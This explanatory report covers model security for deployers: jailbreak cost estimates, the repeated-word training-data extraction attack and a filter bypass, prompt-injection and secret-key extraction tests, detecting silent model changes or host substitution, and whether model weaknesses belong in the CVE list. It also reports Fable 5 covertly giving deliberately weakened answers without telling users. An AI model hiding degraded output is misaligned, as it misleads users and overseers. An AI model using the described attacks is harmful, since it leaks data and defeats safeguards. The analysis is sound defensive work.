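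The cost to an attacker of reaching the harmful result by any available route is a more useful measure than whether old inputs still work. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates this cost for four models from different providers. The cost of reliably getting help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold between models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no jailbreak under an estimated $14,000 that worked across requests. The same method could compare successive versions of a model. If the cost rose from $100 to $10,000 after an update, the shop would have good reason to think its security had improved, even without knowing why.

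### Blocking a technique or removing its cause

A provider that learns of an attack can block the technique or try to remove the flaw that makes it possible. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, published in November 2023, uses software security terms for this distinction, calling the flaw a vulnerability and an attack that uses it an exploit. The researchers had found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly could make it stop repeating it and output memorised training text, including a real person's contact details. A filter could easily block such requests, but the model would still have memorised the text, and other inputs might still trigger the same behaviour.

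By the time the research appeared, OpenAI had begun to block prompts that repeated a single token many times. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how, in January 2024, engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox found a variation that the filter missed and used it to extract training text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported it on January 24 and found five days later that OpenAI had widened the filter to cover it.

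Blocking took OpenAI just five days and required no retraining, but the protection lasts only as long as the filter does. Providers sometimes change a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and a looser filter could expose a weakness that deployers thought was gone.

Someone has to find the cause of a weakness before it can be removed. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found the cause of the repeated-word weakness in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. Language models pay unusually close attention to the first token of a text, which helps them write fluently. An early layer marks that token, and one or two units in the network then amplify the mark. The layer can't distinguish a long run of identical tokens from a first token, so the model amplifies all of them and its output departs from what the prompt asked for.

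Llama 1, 2 and 3 and a Mistral model all had the same mechanism. Llama 3 needed about four times as many repetitions as Llama 2 to trigger it, so a prompt just long enough to work on Llama 2 would have failed on Llama 3 even though the mechanism was still there. Because they knew the mechanism, Yona and colleagues could also trigger it without repeating any word, which would get past a filter that checks only for repetition.

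They then edited the models to keep the responsible unit at its normal level. This prevented the fault in their examples, and scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than two points. However, the repair leaves the memorised text in the weights, where another attack might reach it, and how the fault leads to leaks remains unclear. Yona and colleagues also say that the repair doesn't fully remove the weakness, which is partly inherent in how such models process text. Whether the cause has gone therefore depends on whether it is taken to be the amplified tokens, the memorised text or the design of the model.

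Repairs are difficult even in ordinary software, where a developer can edit the faulty lines. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an attacker against a defender that tried to repair vulnerable programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, though these rounds came from continuing contests and so are not 117 independent repairs. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and found a way around it. A program can therefore remain vulnerable after the reported attack has stopped working.

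### Downloaded copies

A fix in a new version protects only the people who use that version. When a provider runs the model itself, it can switch all its users to another version at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that outside testers found excessively flattering and too ready to encourage self-harm, and it then returned to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI can't recall the copies people have downloaded, and releasing a better version doesn't change them.

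The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies that build on open weights inherit any flaws in them, and that the original developer can't make them adopt an update. Companies that have fine-tuned their copy have a reason to delay updating, since they would have to fine-tune the new version too.

A company that delays updating a model can miss safety improvements. DeepSeek released a new version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in August 2026 and paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to test it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found it substantially safer than the April version. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters around the model recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points. A company running the April weights gets the improvement only if it switches to the August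 weights, and it then has to supply the filters itself.

Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can easily switch such filters off. How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. The shop's customers can't switch off a filter on the shop's server, so the filter can still protect the refunds. But somebody who wants help with a weapon can download the April version and run it without any filter, and no later release from DeepSeek will change that copy.

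Permanent copies do help testers, because the provider can't retire the April weights, so the shop can always try a newly published jailbreak on them too.

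## Knowing which version is running

Retesting a known weakness helps the furniture shop only if the shop knows which model it tested, and the model name in the request often isn't enough to tell. The provider may have pointed an alias at another snapshot, changed a filter or a system prompt, or passed the request to a different model.

### What a name leaves open

Aliases are the easiest names to interpret because providers say openly that the model behind them changes. Names for fixed snapshots can be more misleading. Anthropic commits to not changing the weights or configuration behind such a name, but the routing and safety classifiers can still change, as described earlier.

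System prompts can change as well, sometimes without the company's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

Open-weight models are a further complication because many companies host copies of the same download. A host can save money by compressing the weights, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that this might accidentally affect a model's safety. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in each model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. On one source's copies of CodeLlama 7B, a small programming model, attacks succeeded 19% of the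 time without compression and 58% of the time with 4-bit weights. On a 4-bit copy from another source, they succeeded only 15% of the time, so even the name and compression level together don't determine how secure a copy is. Compression can also make attacks less successful. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 21% of the time without compression and 10% with 8-bit weights, but 32% with 2-bit weights.

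The shop might also buy its assistant from a software supplier that rents the model from somebody else. If the supplier advertises only "AI-powered replies", the shop can't look up the model's retirement date or tell whether a newly published attack applies to it.

### Two models behind the name Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its classifiers blocked requests about offensive hacking and biology, and the older Opus 4.8 could answer them instead. A request sent to Fable 5 could therefore be answered by either of two models with different security. In Franco's jailbreak tests, persuasion attacks worked about seven times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5.

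A deployer's overall risk then depends on how often the switch happens. Suppose prompt injection works 1% of the time on the main model and 10% of the time on the fallback model, and 8% of requests go to the fallback. The combined rate is

$$0.92 \times 1\% + 0.08 \times 10\% = 1.72\%$$

If a stricter classifier doubles the share of diverted requests to 16%, the combined rate rises to 2.44%, although neither model has changed.

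The 8% is realistic for general use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. Another firm, Vals AI, found that the classifiers blocked almost every question on biology or cybersecurity. It published two scores for a test of graduate-level science, neither of which measures Fable 5 alone: 93.18% with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, and 55.56% with each blocked question counted as a failure.

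The response a customer received also depended on the customer's own software. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that developers had to ask for the fallback in every request, with no setting for the whole account. If the shop's normal requests included it but its "try again" button didn't, a blocked email could get an answer from Opus 4.8 the first time and a refusal the second. At launch, the automatic fallback wasn't available through Amazon Bedrock or Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so developers there had to handle the switch in their own code.

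Each API reply names the model that answered, and a usage record lists every model tried. But once a conversation has switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, later messages can go straight to Opus 4.8 without the marker that shows a switch. For example, if a shop's customer asks about a toxic wood preservative and then requests a refund, the first question could affect which model handles the refund. If the shop logs only the model it requested, it will attribute Opus 4.8's mistakes to Fable 5.

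Anthropic also changed the switching rules without changing the model's name. It withdrew Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls and brought it back on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. By August, when Anthropic loosened the biology classifier, it was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

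Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that at launch Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing cutting-edge AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this restriction in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Logging model names wouldn't have exposed it, because the weakened answers came from Fable 5 itself.

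### What providers promise

The three largest providers make different promises about versions, and similar-looking names can mean different things. Anthropic's newer undated names refer to fixed snapshots, as described earlier. By contrast, a 2025 edition of Google's *Gemini models* says that gemini-2.0-flash points to the latest stable version, and that only a numbered name such as gemini-2.0-flash-001 points to a specific one. Yet the same document lists gemini-2.5-pro, which has no number at the end, as a stable version, so a developer could reasonably read that name as either a fixed version or a pointer to the latest one.

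| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Dated snapshots | All model names except older aliases | Specific stable versions, which "usually don't change" (2025 wording) |
| Notice before retirement | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models | An "earliest" shutdown date for stable models (2025 wording) |
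| Example | GPT-5: six months | Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending January 22, 2027 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: released February 2025, shutdown no earlier than February 2026 |

Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as turning the model off completely, but, as described earlier, Google has also rerouted requests from a retired model to its successor. Google's 2025 rules for experimental models allowed it to swap one for another without notice.

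The notice periods have exceptions in practice. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half the stated minimum for generally available models, which these appear to be. OpenAI didn't state in the schedule whether its exception for safety or compliance applied. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves.

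OpenAI's and Anthropic's notice periods cover only retirement, so either company can introduce a new classifier without notice. Providers could record such changes the way Google Cloud does for Model Armor, a filter it sells separately from its models. Google publishes a dated history of the filter's versions and lets customers set which one they use. The shop could therefore log one version for the model and another for the filter. Protection can also vary by region. Google introduced a new detection model for jailbreaks and prompt injection on May 25, 2026, but the jailbreak and injection filter wasn't available in Mumbai until June 16 or in Singapore until June 22.

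Version 4, released in September, contains minor changes in response to reported false alarms. The history gives no error rates, so the shop would have to rerun its injection tests to find out whether the filter now also misses more attacks.

### Three ways to detect a change

A deployer that can't rely on announcements can send the model the same requests on a schedule and look for differences in the responses. Chauvin and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. They made 290 altered copies of five small open models, for example by training a model slightly further or deleting some of its weights, and tested how well each method distinguished the copies from the originals.

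The simplest method is to repeat a fixed set of test questions. Chauvin and colleagues asked both models the same 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, ten times each. For each question, they calculated each model's share of correct answers, then averaged the differences between the models across all the questions. A tester can check whether the result is larger than chance would produce by making the same comparison many times between two sets of answers from the unchanged model.

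The second method compares samples of ordinary output, with no need for correct answers. The researchers sent 25 prompts and collected replies of up to 50 tokens. For any two replies to the same prompt, let $k$ be the share of positions at which they have the same token. The method then compares the average similarity within each period with the average similarity between periods:

$$\text{difference} = \bar{k}_{\text{old, old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old, new}}$$

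If old replies match each other at 30% of positions, new replies also match each other at 30%, and old replies match new ones at only 20%, the difference is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.20. If the model hasn't changed, the difference should be close to zero.

The third method tracks token probabilities, and it needs much less text:

1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and request one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
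2. Repeat the request, because the probabilities vary slightly even when the model is unchanged. Other customers' requests and differences between chips both affect them.
3. Take the logarithm of each probability and average it for each token, giving $\bar{a}_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{\text{new}}$ for token $i$.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\text{new}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{old}}\right|$$

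5. Mix the old and new replies, split them at random into two groups, and calculate $S$ again. After many such splits, the share that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose the model has three likely tokens. One falls from 50% to 40%, another rises from 20% to 30%, and the third stays at 10%. The log probabilities change by about 0.22, 0.41 and 0, so $S$ is about 0.21. If random splits rarely give a value that high, something has changed.

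In the results below, the score is the probability that a method finds a larger difference for an altered model than for an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs assume that a deployer sends every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Output samples | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

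The margins of error for the first and third scores overlap, so the clearest advantage of token probabilities is their lower price. They also reliably detected much smaller changes, down to the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, compared with one in 16 for the test questions and one in two for the output samples. All three methods struggled to detect a common form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so the scores may not apply to the frontier models that most deployers rent.

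Availability is a bigger limitation. Only 23% of the working endpoints (model services) that Chauvin and colleagues tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned token probabilities. Claude doesn't provide them, so Claude customers have to use one of the other two methods. The researchers kept randomness low for their test questions, which makes small changes easier to see. Anthropic removed the settings that control randomness from the October 2026 version of its API, and Claude models from 4.7 onwards had already rejected any value other than the default. Testers of those models will probably need to repeat each question more times.

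Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% significance threshold, an hourly test would raise about 438 a year ($8{,}760 \times 0.05$) even if the model never changed. A weekly test would raise two or three, but could miss a real change for days.

None of these scores measures security. Token probabilities can shift because the host bought new chips and stay the same when a protection disappears. The letter "x" wouldn't trigger a cybersecurity classifier, so this method would almost certainly have missed the stricter one that Fable 5 got in July. The shop could detect such a change by building its fixed test set from emails with hidden instructions, borderline requests and harmless questions that a filter might block. This costs more, but it's the only one of the three approaches that can show directly whether a requirement still holds. A sensible compromise is to run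 the token-probability test every hour where it's available, and the full security tests after each alarm and on a slower regular schedule.

DailyBench, a public monitoring project, tested five models four times a day on a set of standard questions. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Changes on real services

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked token probabilities on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

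They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks, which hosts open models, had the highest rate, at 2.2 per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, even though a customer might expect a model with public weights to stay the same.

Nobody outside the companies knows what most of these changes were. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers' questions. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed. The strict threshold will also have missed smaller changes, so the estimate of 0.86 per year could be too high or too low. It suggests that a deployer using a hosted open model should expect the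 service to change about once a year without explanation.

The absence of detected changes at OpenAI is harder to interpret. It covers a total of 6.9 years of tracking across the 19 endpoints, which is still consistent with each endpoint changing every two or three years. The tracking would also have missed changes to filters that a one-letter prompt doesn't trigger.

### Hosts that hide a substitution

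A host that secretly serves a cheaper model has a reason to evade these tests. It could recognise the monitoring prompts and send only those to the real model, or it could send just some of all requests to the cheaper one. If it diverts 10% of requests, a tester who sends ten has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of never reaching the cheaper model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that comparing output samples works against some of these tricks and fails against others, while token probabilities give stronger assurance where the host supplies them. (A host could fake those too, though Chauvin and colleagues think that the damage to its reputation, if discovered, would outweigh the benefit.)

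For an open-weight model, the tester can also run a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the host's replies among the copy's replies to the same prompt. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly, whereas a substitute's ranks would tend to bunch together. The prompts look like ordinary traffic, so the host can't easily single them out.

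Comparing a host with a trusted copy is difficult because honest hosts run the same model on different hardware and software and get slightly different results. A test that is too sensitive would flag them all. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to tolerate these differences. In its evaluation, it kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 honest endpoints, which covered two model families, and needed a few hundred requests to detect a host that answered 10% of requests with a different model. Each check cost cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. Customers can therefore detect secret substitution of an open model cheaply, at least for methods like those in the evaluation. No comparable check exists for GPT or Claude, because customers can't get a trusted copy.

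In principle, a provider could supply a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a reply. Chauvin and colleagues note that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a support assistant. A faster method exists, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

### Research on unidentified models

Concern about changing models became widespread in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running directly even when the code was correct. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that a change in behaviour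 isn't a loss of ability. Chauvin and colleagues add that OpenAI had openly presented the March and June models as different versions, so the study didn't uncover a hidden change.

The objection is right about ability, but it matters less for security. If the shop's assistant starts obeying instructions hidden in emails, the shop loses money even if the model can still tell those instructions from its owner's.

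Security researchers often don't say which version of a model they studied. Evertz and colleagues found that 53 of the 72 papers they reviewed (74%) lacked the details needed to identify the exact model, such as the snapshot or the compression level. Another nine lacked such details for part of their work. None of the papers discussed the problem, although all of them had appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences.

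The missing details can change a paper's conclusions. In the secret-key test, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time on the January 2024 one, so a paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could be describing either. The two GPT-4 snapshots were much closer, at 9.6% and 8.1%. Evertz and colleagues also repeated a published hate speech detection method whose description identified the model only as "GPT-4". The method caught 82% of the hateful posts with one GPT-4 snapshot and 41% with another.

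Microsoft handled the same problem better when it released an update to Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, under the same name. It published test scores for both versions and recorded the exact revision, so anyone who had tested the old weights could tell that their results no longer applied to the current download.

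## Whether model weaknesses can be catalogued like software vulnerabilities

A deployer that knows which model version it runs still has to find out what flaws that version has. For ordinary software, it can often look them up in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each known flaw an identifier and a short record. The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains the list with US government backing. Language models have no equivalent list, and security specialists disagree about whether one is possible.

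### What a CVE record tells a deployer

Suppose the furniture shop built its assistant with Strands Agents Tools, an Amazon package that lets a model run programs. The record for CVE-2026-78379, reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, describes a flaw in versions before 0.8.5 that could let a crafted prompt make an agent run code without the required human approval. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 or later fixes the flaw.

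The shop doesn't need to understand the attack, because a scanner that compares installed software with the CVE list would flag version 0.8.4 on its server until the shop upgraded to 0.8.5. This works because "0.8.5" refers to one set of files, so everyone who installs it gets the same repair.

A catalogue of model weaknesses could be useful without being perfect, since CVE records have problems too. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) reports that participants at a meeting of CVE Numbering Authorities, the organisations that issue CVE identifiers, ranked the affected systems as the most important information after the identifier itself. They complained, however, that people misunderstand that field and fill it in inconsistently. Information about patches is often missing.

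Some flaws involving language models already fit the format used to catalogue software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that let attackers extract private discussions. The record gives three exact ranges of affected versions, the latest of which starts at 17.8 and ends before 17.8.2. It can be this precise because it describes GitLab's application, which has numbered releases, and not the model behind it.

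### The same fields for a jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, has tried to record jailbreaks in a similar way. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on most of the best-known chatbots.

| Field | Flaw in Amazon's package | The two jailbreaks |
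|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-78379 | VU#667211, CERT/CC's own number |
| Affected | Versions before 0.8.5 | Eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with no model versions |
| Fixed in | Version 0.8.5 | No version; vendors "have altered services" |
| How a deployer can check | Compare version numbers | Try the attacks and judge the replies |

In a catalogue entry for a model weakness, only the identifier is as useful as it is in an entry for a software vulnerability. CERT/CC contacted seven vendors and lists six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as having given no statement. It doesn't know whether those six vendors' services were affected.

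DeepSeek did reply, which made the record more confusing. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but also names it among the affected services. DeepSeek's statement called the report a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. The shop couldn't have told from this whether its assistant was at risk in April 2025, let alone whether the models now offered under those names are at risk.

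Naming the affected model helps only a little. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes an earlier jailbreak of a single product. When CERT/CC tried it, ChatGPT removed the tester's prompt for violating its policies and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC says OpenAI has "mitigated" the problem but doesn't give a fixed version. OpenAI could have changed the weights, a filter or ChatGPT's system prompt. A deployer that used GPT-4o through the API would have needed to know which, because a change to ChatGPT's system prompt wouldn't have protected it.

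Model weaknesses are also hard to catalogue because an attack may succeed only some of the time. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) treats this statistical behavior as one of two main differences between machine learning and traditional software, the other being that concerns such as bias often fall outside the usual definition of a vulnerability. Version 0.8.4 of Amazon's package has the flaw and 0.8.5 doesn't, but a jailbreak may work on 40% of attempts against one model version and 5% against the next. A tester who tried it only 20 times on the newer version could easily see no successes and record the weakness as fixed.

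A useful record would therefore have to give the number of attempts, the judge, the settings and the success rate at which the weakness counts as fixed. A scanner would have to attack the model to confirm the result, rather than just read a version number. The CWE entry on prompt injection, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, recommends this kind of testing, with known attacks adapted to the particular model or system.

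### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

The chipmaker NVIDIA thinks weaknesses in models generally don't belong on the CVE list, even with better record-keeping. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* starts from the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality (roughly, secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with data) or availability (the service keeps running).

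NVIDIA would test any proposed CVE for a model by asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It argues that the answer to both questions is almost always no, because the model is working as designed, all models share the weakness, and the fix belongs in the application.

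#### "The model is working as designed"

NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In a blind SQL injection attack, an attacker sends crafted queries to a website and extracts secret data one bit at a time. The database answers every query correctly, and the flaw is in the website that passed them on. In the same way, NVIDIA argues, a jailbroken model is only applying its weights to an input, and the application should have caught the malicious prompt.

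Whether this argument is convincing depends on what a model is meant to do. If it is only meant to turn inputs into outputs, it can never fail. By that definition, even a model that an attacker secretly sabotaged during training works as designed, yet NVIDIA accepts that such a model might deserve a CVE. A program can likewise be flawed even though the processor runs it exactly as written.

The database comparison also leaves out refusals. Providers train language models to refuse malicious questions, which developers don't normally do with databases. If a model answers a question its provider trained it to refuse, part of the design has failed. But providers don't promise perfect refusals, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A single successful jailbreak therefore doesn't break a promise, although a large fall from a published level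 of resistance might.

NVIDIA's argument about the definition itself is stronger. A chatbot that explains how to make an illegal drug may have done something dangerous, but it hasn't exposed anybody's data or interrupted a service. According to Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, the CVE Program's working group on AI made a similar distinction in its early work. Prompt injections that merely get past a model's detection generally wouldn't qualify for a CVE, while those that expose personal data or hidden functions could. Under that rule, the email that makes the shop's assistant talk like a pirate wouldn't qualify, but one that makes it send out another customer's address might.

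#### "All models share the weakness"

Any model that accepts unrestricted queries is open to some form of extraction, manipulation or jailbreak. NVIDIA argues that a CVE for one model would merely restate this.

Version-specific regressions are the best reply, because even if models share a type of weakness, they are not equally exposed to it. For example, the secret-key attacks described earlier worked more than three times as often on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo as on the one before it. A deployer choosing between the two could have used that information.

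NVIDIA's own analogy to SQL injection supports this reply. SQL injection is also a general type of weakness, and it has affected many products. The security community describes the type once, in the CWE catalogue, and gives a separate CVE to each flaw found in a particular product. The catalogue already has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. According to that entry, jailbreaks may have a different underlying weakness. CWE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)* lists a group that looks for other AI weaknesses missing from the catalogue. The presence of a weakness in every model is a good reason for a CWE entry, but it doesn't rule out records for particular versions.

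Most of the regressions measured so far would be hard to record as CVEs. Listing the January snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo as affected and the November one as safe would be wrong, because some attacks worked on both. The record would have to include the rise in the attack success rate from 4.6% to 16.1% under a particular test, which is closer to a benchmark result than to a description of a flaw.

The reply is more convincing for a specific attack that nearly always succeeds, such as the DeepSeek-V3.2 jailbreak that still worked on V4-Pro. A public record of that jailbreak would have given DeepSeek and its deployers an obvious test to run before they adopted the newer model.

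#### "The remedy lies in the application"

NVIDIA wants deployers to control access to a model, watch for suspicious queries and filter outputs. This is good advice, because a shop is much safer if staff must approve every refund, whatever its model does.

But the deployer can't apply every remedy. NVIDIA recommends differential privacy "at the system level" against leaks of training data, but developers usually apply it during training, so a deployer can't add it to a model that somebody else has already trained. When Dropbox's engineers found a way around OpenAI's filter for repeated words, OpenAI widened the filter for everybody. Each deployer could have built its own filter, but only if it had known about the problem.

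The main weakness of this premise is that the shop still needs to be told about the problem, even if it has to make the fix itself. CVE records for ordinary software can include workarounds for customers who can't upgrade, and a record for a model could do the same.

#### The risk of too many records

NVIDIA also warns that CVEs for models would add noise, and recent experience supports this. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum in July 2026 about AI tools that find flaws in software. Some participants reported at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before, with many duplicates and false alarms, and said checking them had become the main bottleneck.

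An automated search can produce hundreds of working jailbreak variations against one model, and each might also work on several versions and several providers' models. If every combination had its own identifier, the list would be too long to be useful. A workable catalogue would have to group attacks by technique or result, and its maintainers would have to decide when two weaknesses are the same.

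### The exception for poisoned weights

NVIDIA makes one exception for deliberately backdoored models, which it accepts may deserve a CVE because their behaviour is reproducible and specific to one set of weights. An attacker who can slip malicious examples into a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Even for these models, NVIDIA thinks checks on where the data and weights came from are often a better solution.

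A model most resembles ordinary software when the problem is a poisoned copy of an open-weight model that somebody has uploaded. The copy's files have an exact digital fingerprint, so a scanner could search a company's servers for it. The company could then delete the copy and download a clean one.

*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that backdoored models and poisoned datasets fall outside the CVE Program's scope because the program has dealt only with vulnerabilities and not with malicious components. The company wants a catalogue of security risks to AI systems, built into established frameworks such as CVE because organisations already use them. It sells security products and would benefit from such a catalogue, but its description of what CVE has left out so far is compatible with NVIDIA's exception, which concerns what the list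 could include.

The exception wouldn't help the furniture shop much, because the shop rents its model through an API and can't inspect the weights. Also, most of the regressions described so far came from a provider's ordinary updates, with no attacker involved.

### What the CVE list covers now

OpenAI can issue CVE identifiers for its own products. The policy that OpenAI (2025) published in November excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour, which the company asks people to report through separate channels. Under the policy, OpenAI will also generally not reserve a CVE for flaws on its own servers. It issues them mainly for flaws in software that it distributes, including flaws that users have to act on themselves.

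The exclusion of server-side flaws matters as much as the exclusion of jailbreaks. If prompt injection could make a ChatGPT feature reveal personal data, the working group's early rule might allow a CVE because data has leaked, but OpenAI would probably fix the problem on its own servers and issue no identifier. Keller cites seven reported issues in ChatGPT that attackers might have used to obtain personal data, and says that such cases typically don't get CVEs.

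Leaving out server-side flaws makes some sense, because customers have nothing to install. But by December 2024, both Microsoft and Google had started to publish "no action" CVEs for flaws they had already fixed in their cloud services, according to the CVE Board (2024), which oversees the programme. From a record like this, the furniture shop could learn why its assistant changed on a certain day, and would know to check whether anybody had exploited the flaw before then.

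The CVE Program has been trying to settle its position on AI problems since August 2024, when it formed the AI working group. At the Board's December meeting, one member called guidance urgent because outside organisations might otherwise decide what counts. The group then surveyed its members about which AI problems deserve a CVE. In January, the CVE Board (2025) heard that the survey had produced "surprisingly mixed results".

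Progress after that was slow. According to the CVE Program (2025), the group planned to review the first draft of a "playbook" in May 2025, along with a proposal to tag AI-related records, but later moved the draft to July. By October 1, the CVE Board (2025) had a draft to discuss, which covered prompt injection and flaws in the way software loads model files. The group's main message, close to NVIDIA's, was that most problems arise in applications that use models and not in the models themselves. The Board hadn't decided whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

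The programme doesn't appear to have finished the playbook since then. The published notes from its July 2026 forum don't mention it and record no clear agreement on wider changes to the programme. Attention seems to have moved to using AI to find flaws in other software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could issue CVEs for flaws their systems discover. They would have to provide reproducible evidence and, where possible, the range of affected releases, both of which CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks lack.

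Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, measured how many records in the CVE list concern AI. A system of AI agents sorted about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025, with one agent proposing a category and another criticising the choice. It classed roughly 2,000 (about 1.57%) as relevant to AI. Two thirds of these were traditional flaws in the software and components used to build AI systems. Only about 670 (0.52% of all the records) involved attacks on AI itself, though such records became more common from 2024.

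The smaller figure is uncertain. If the system had wrongly labelled one in 200 of the other records as an attack on AI, it would have produced about 640 wrong labels. The count also doesn't measure how common these weaknesses are, because policies like OpenAI's keep most jailbreaks off the list.

### How the suspension of Fable 5 led to a severity scale

A software deployer needs to identify a flaw and know how urgent it is. Software flaws usually have a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when one contributed to the withdrawal of a major model.

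Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

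Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It had also set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and said the bypass had only allowed requests within that margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison with other models is relevant because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

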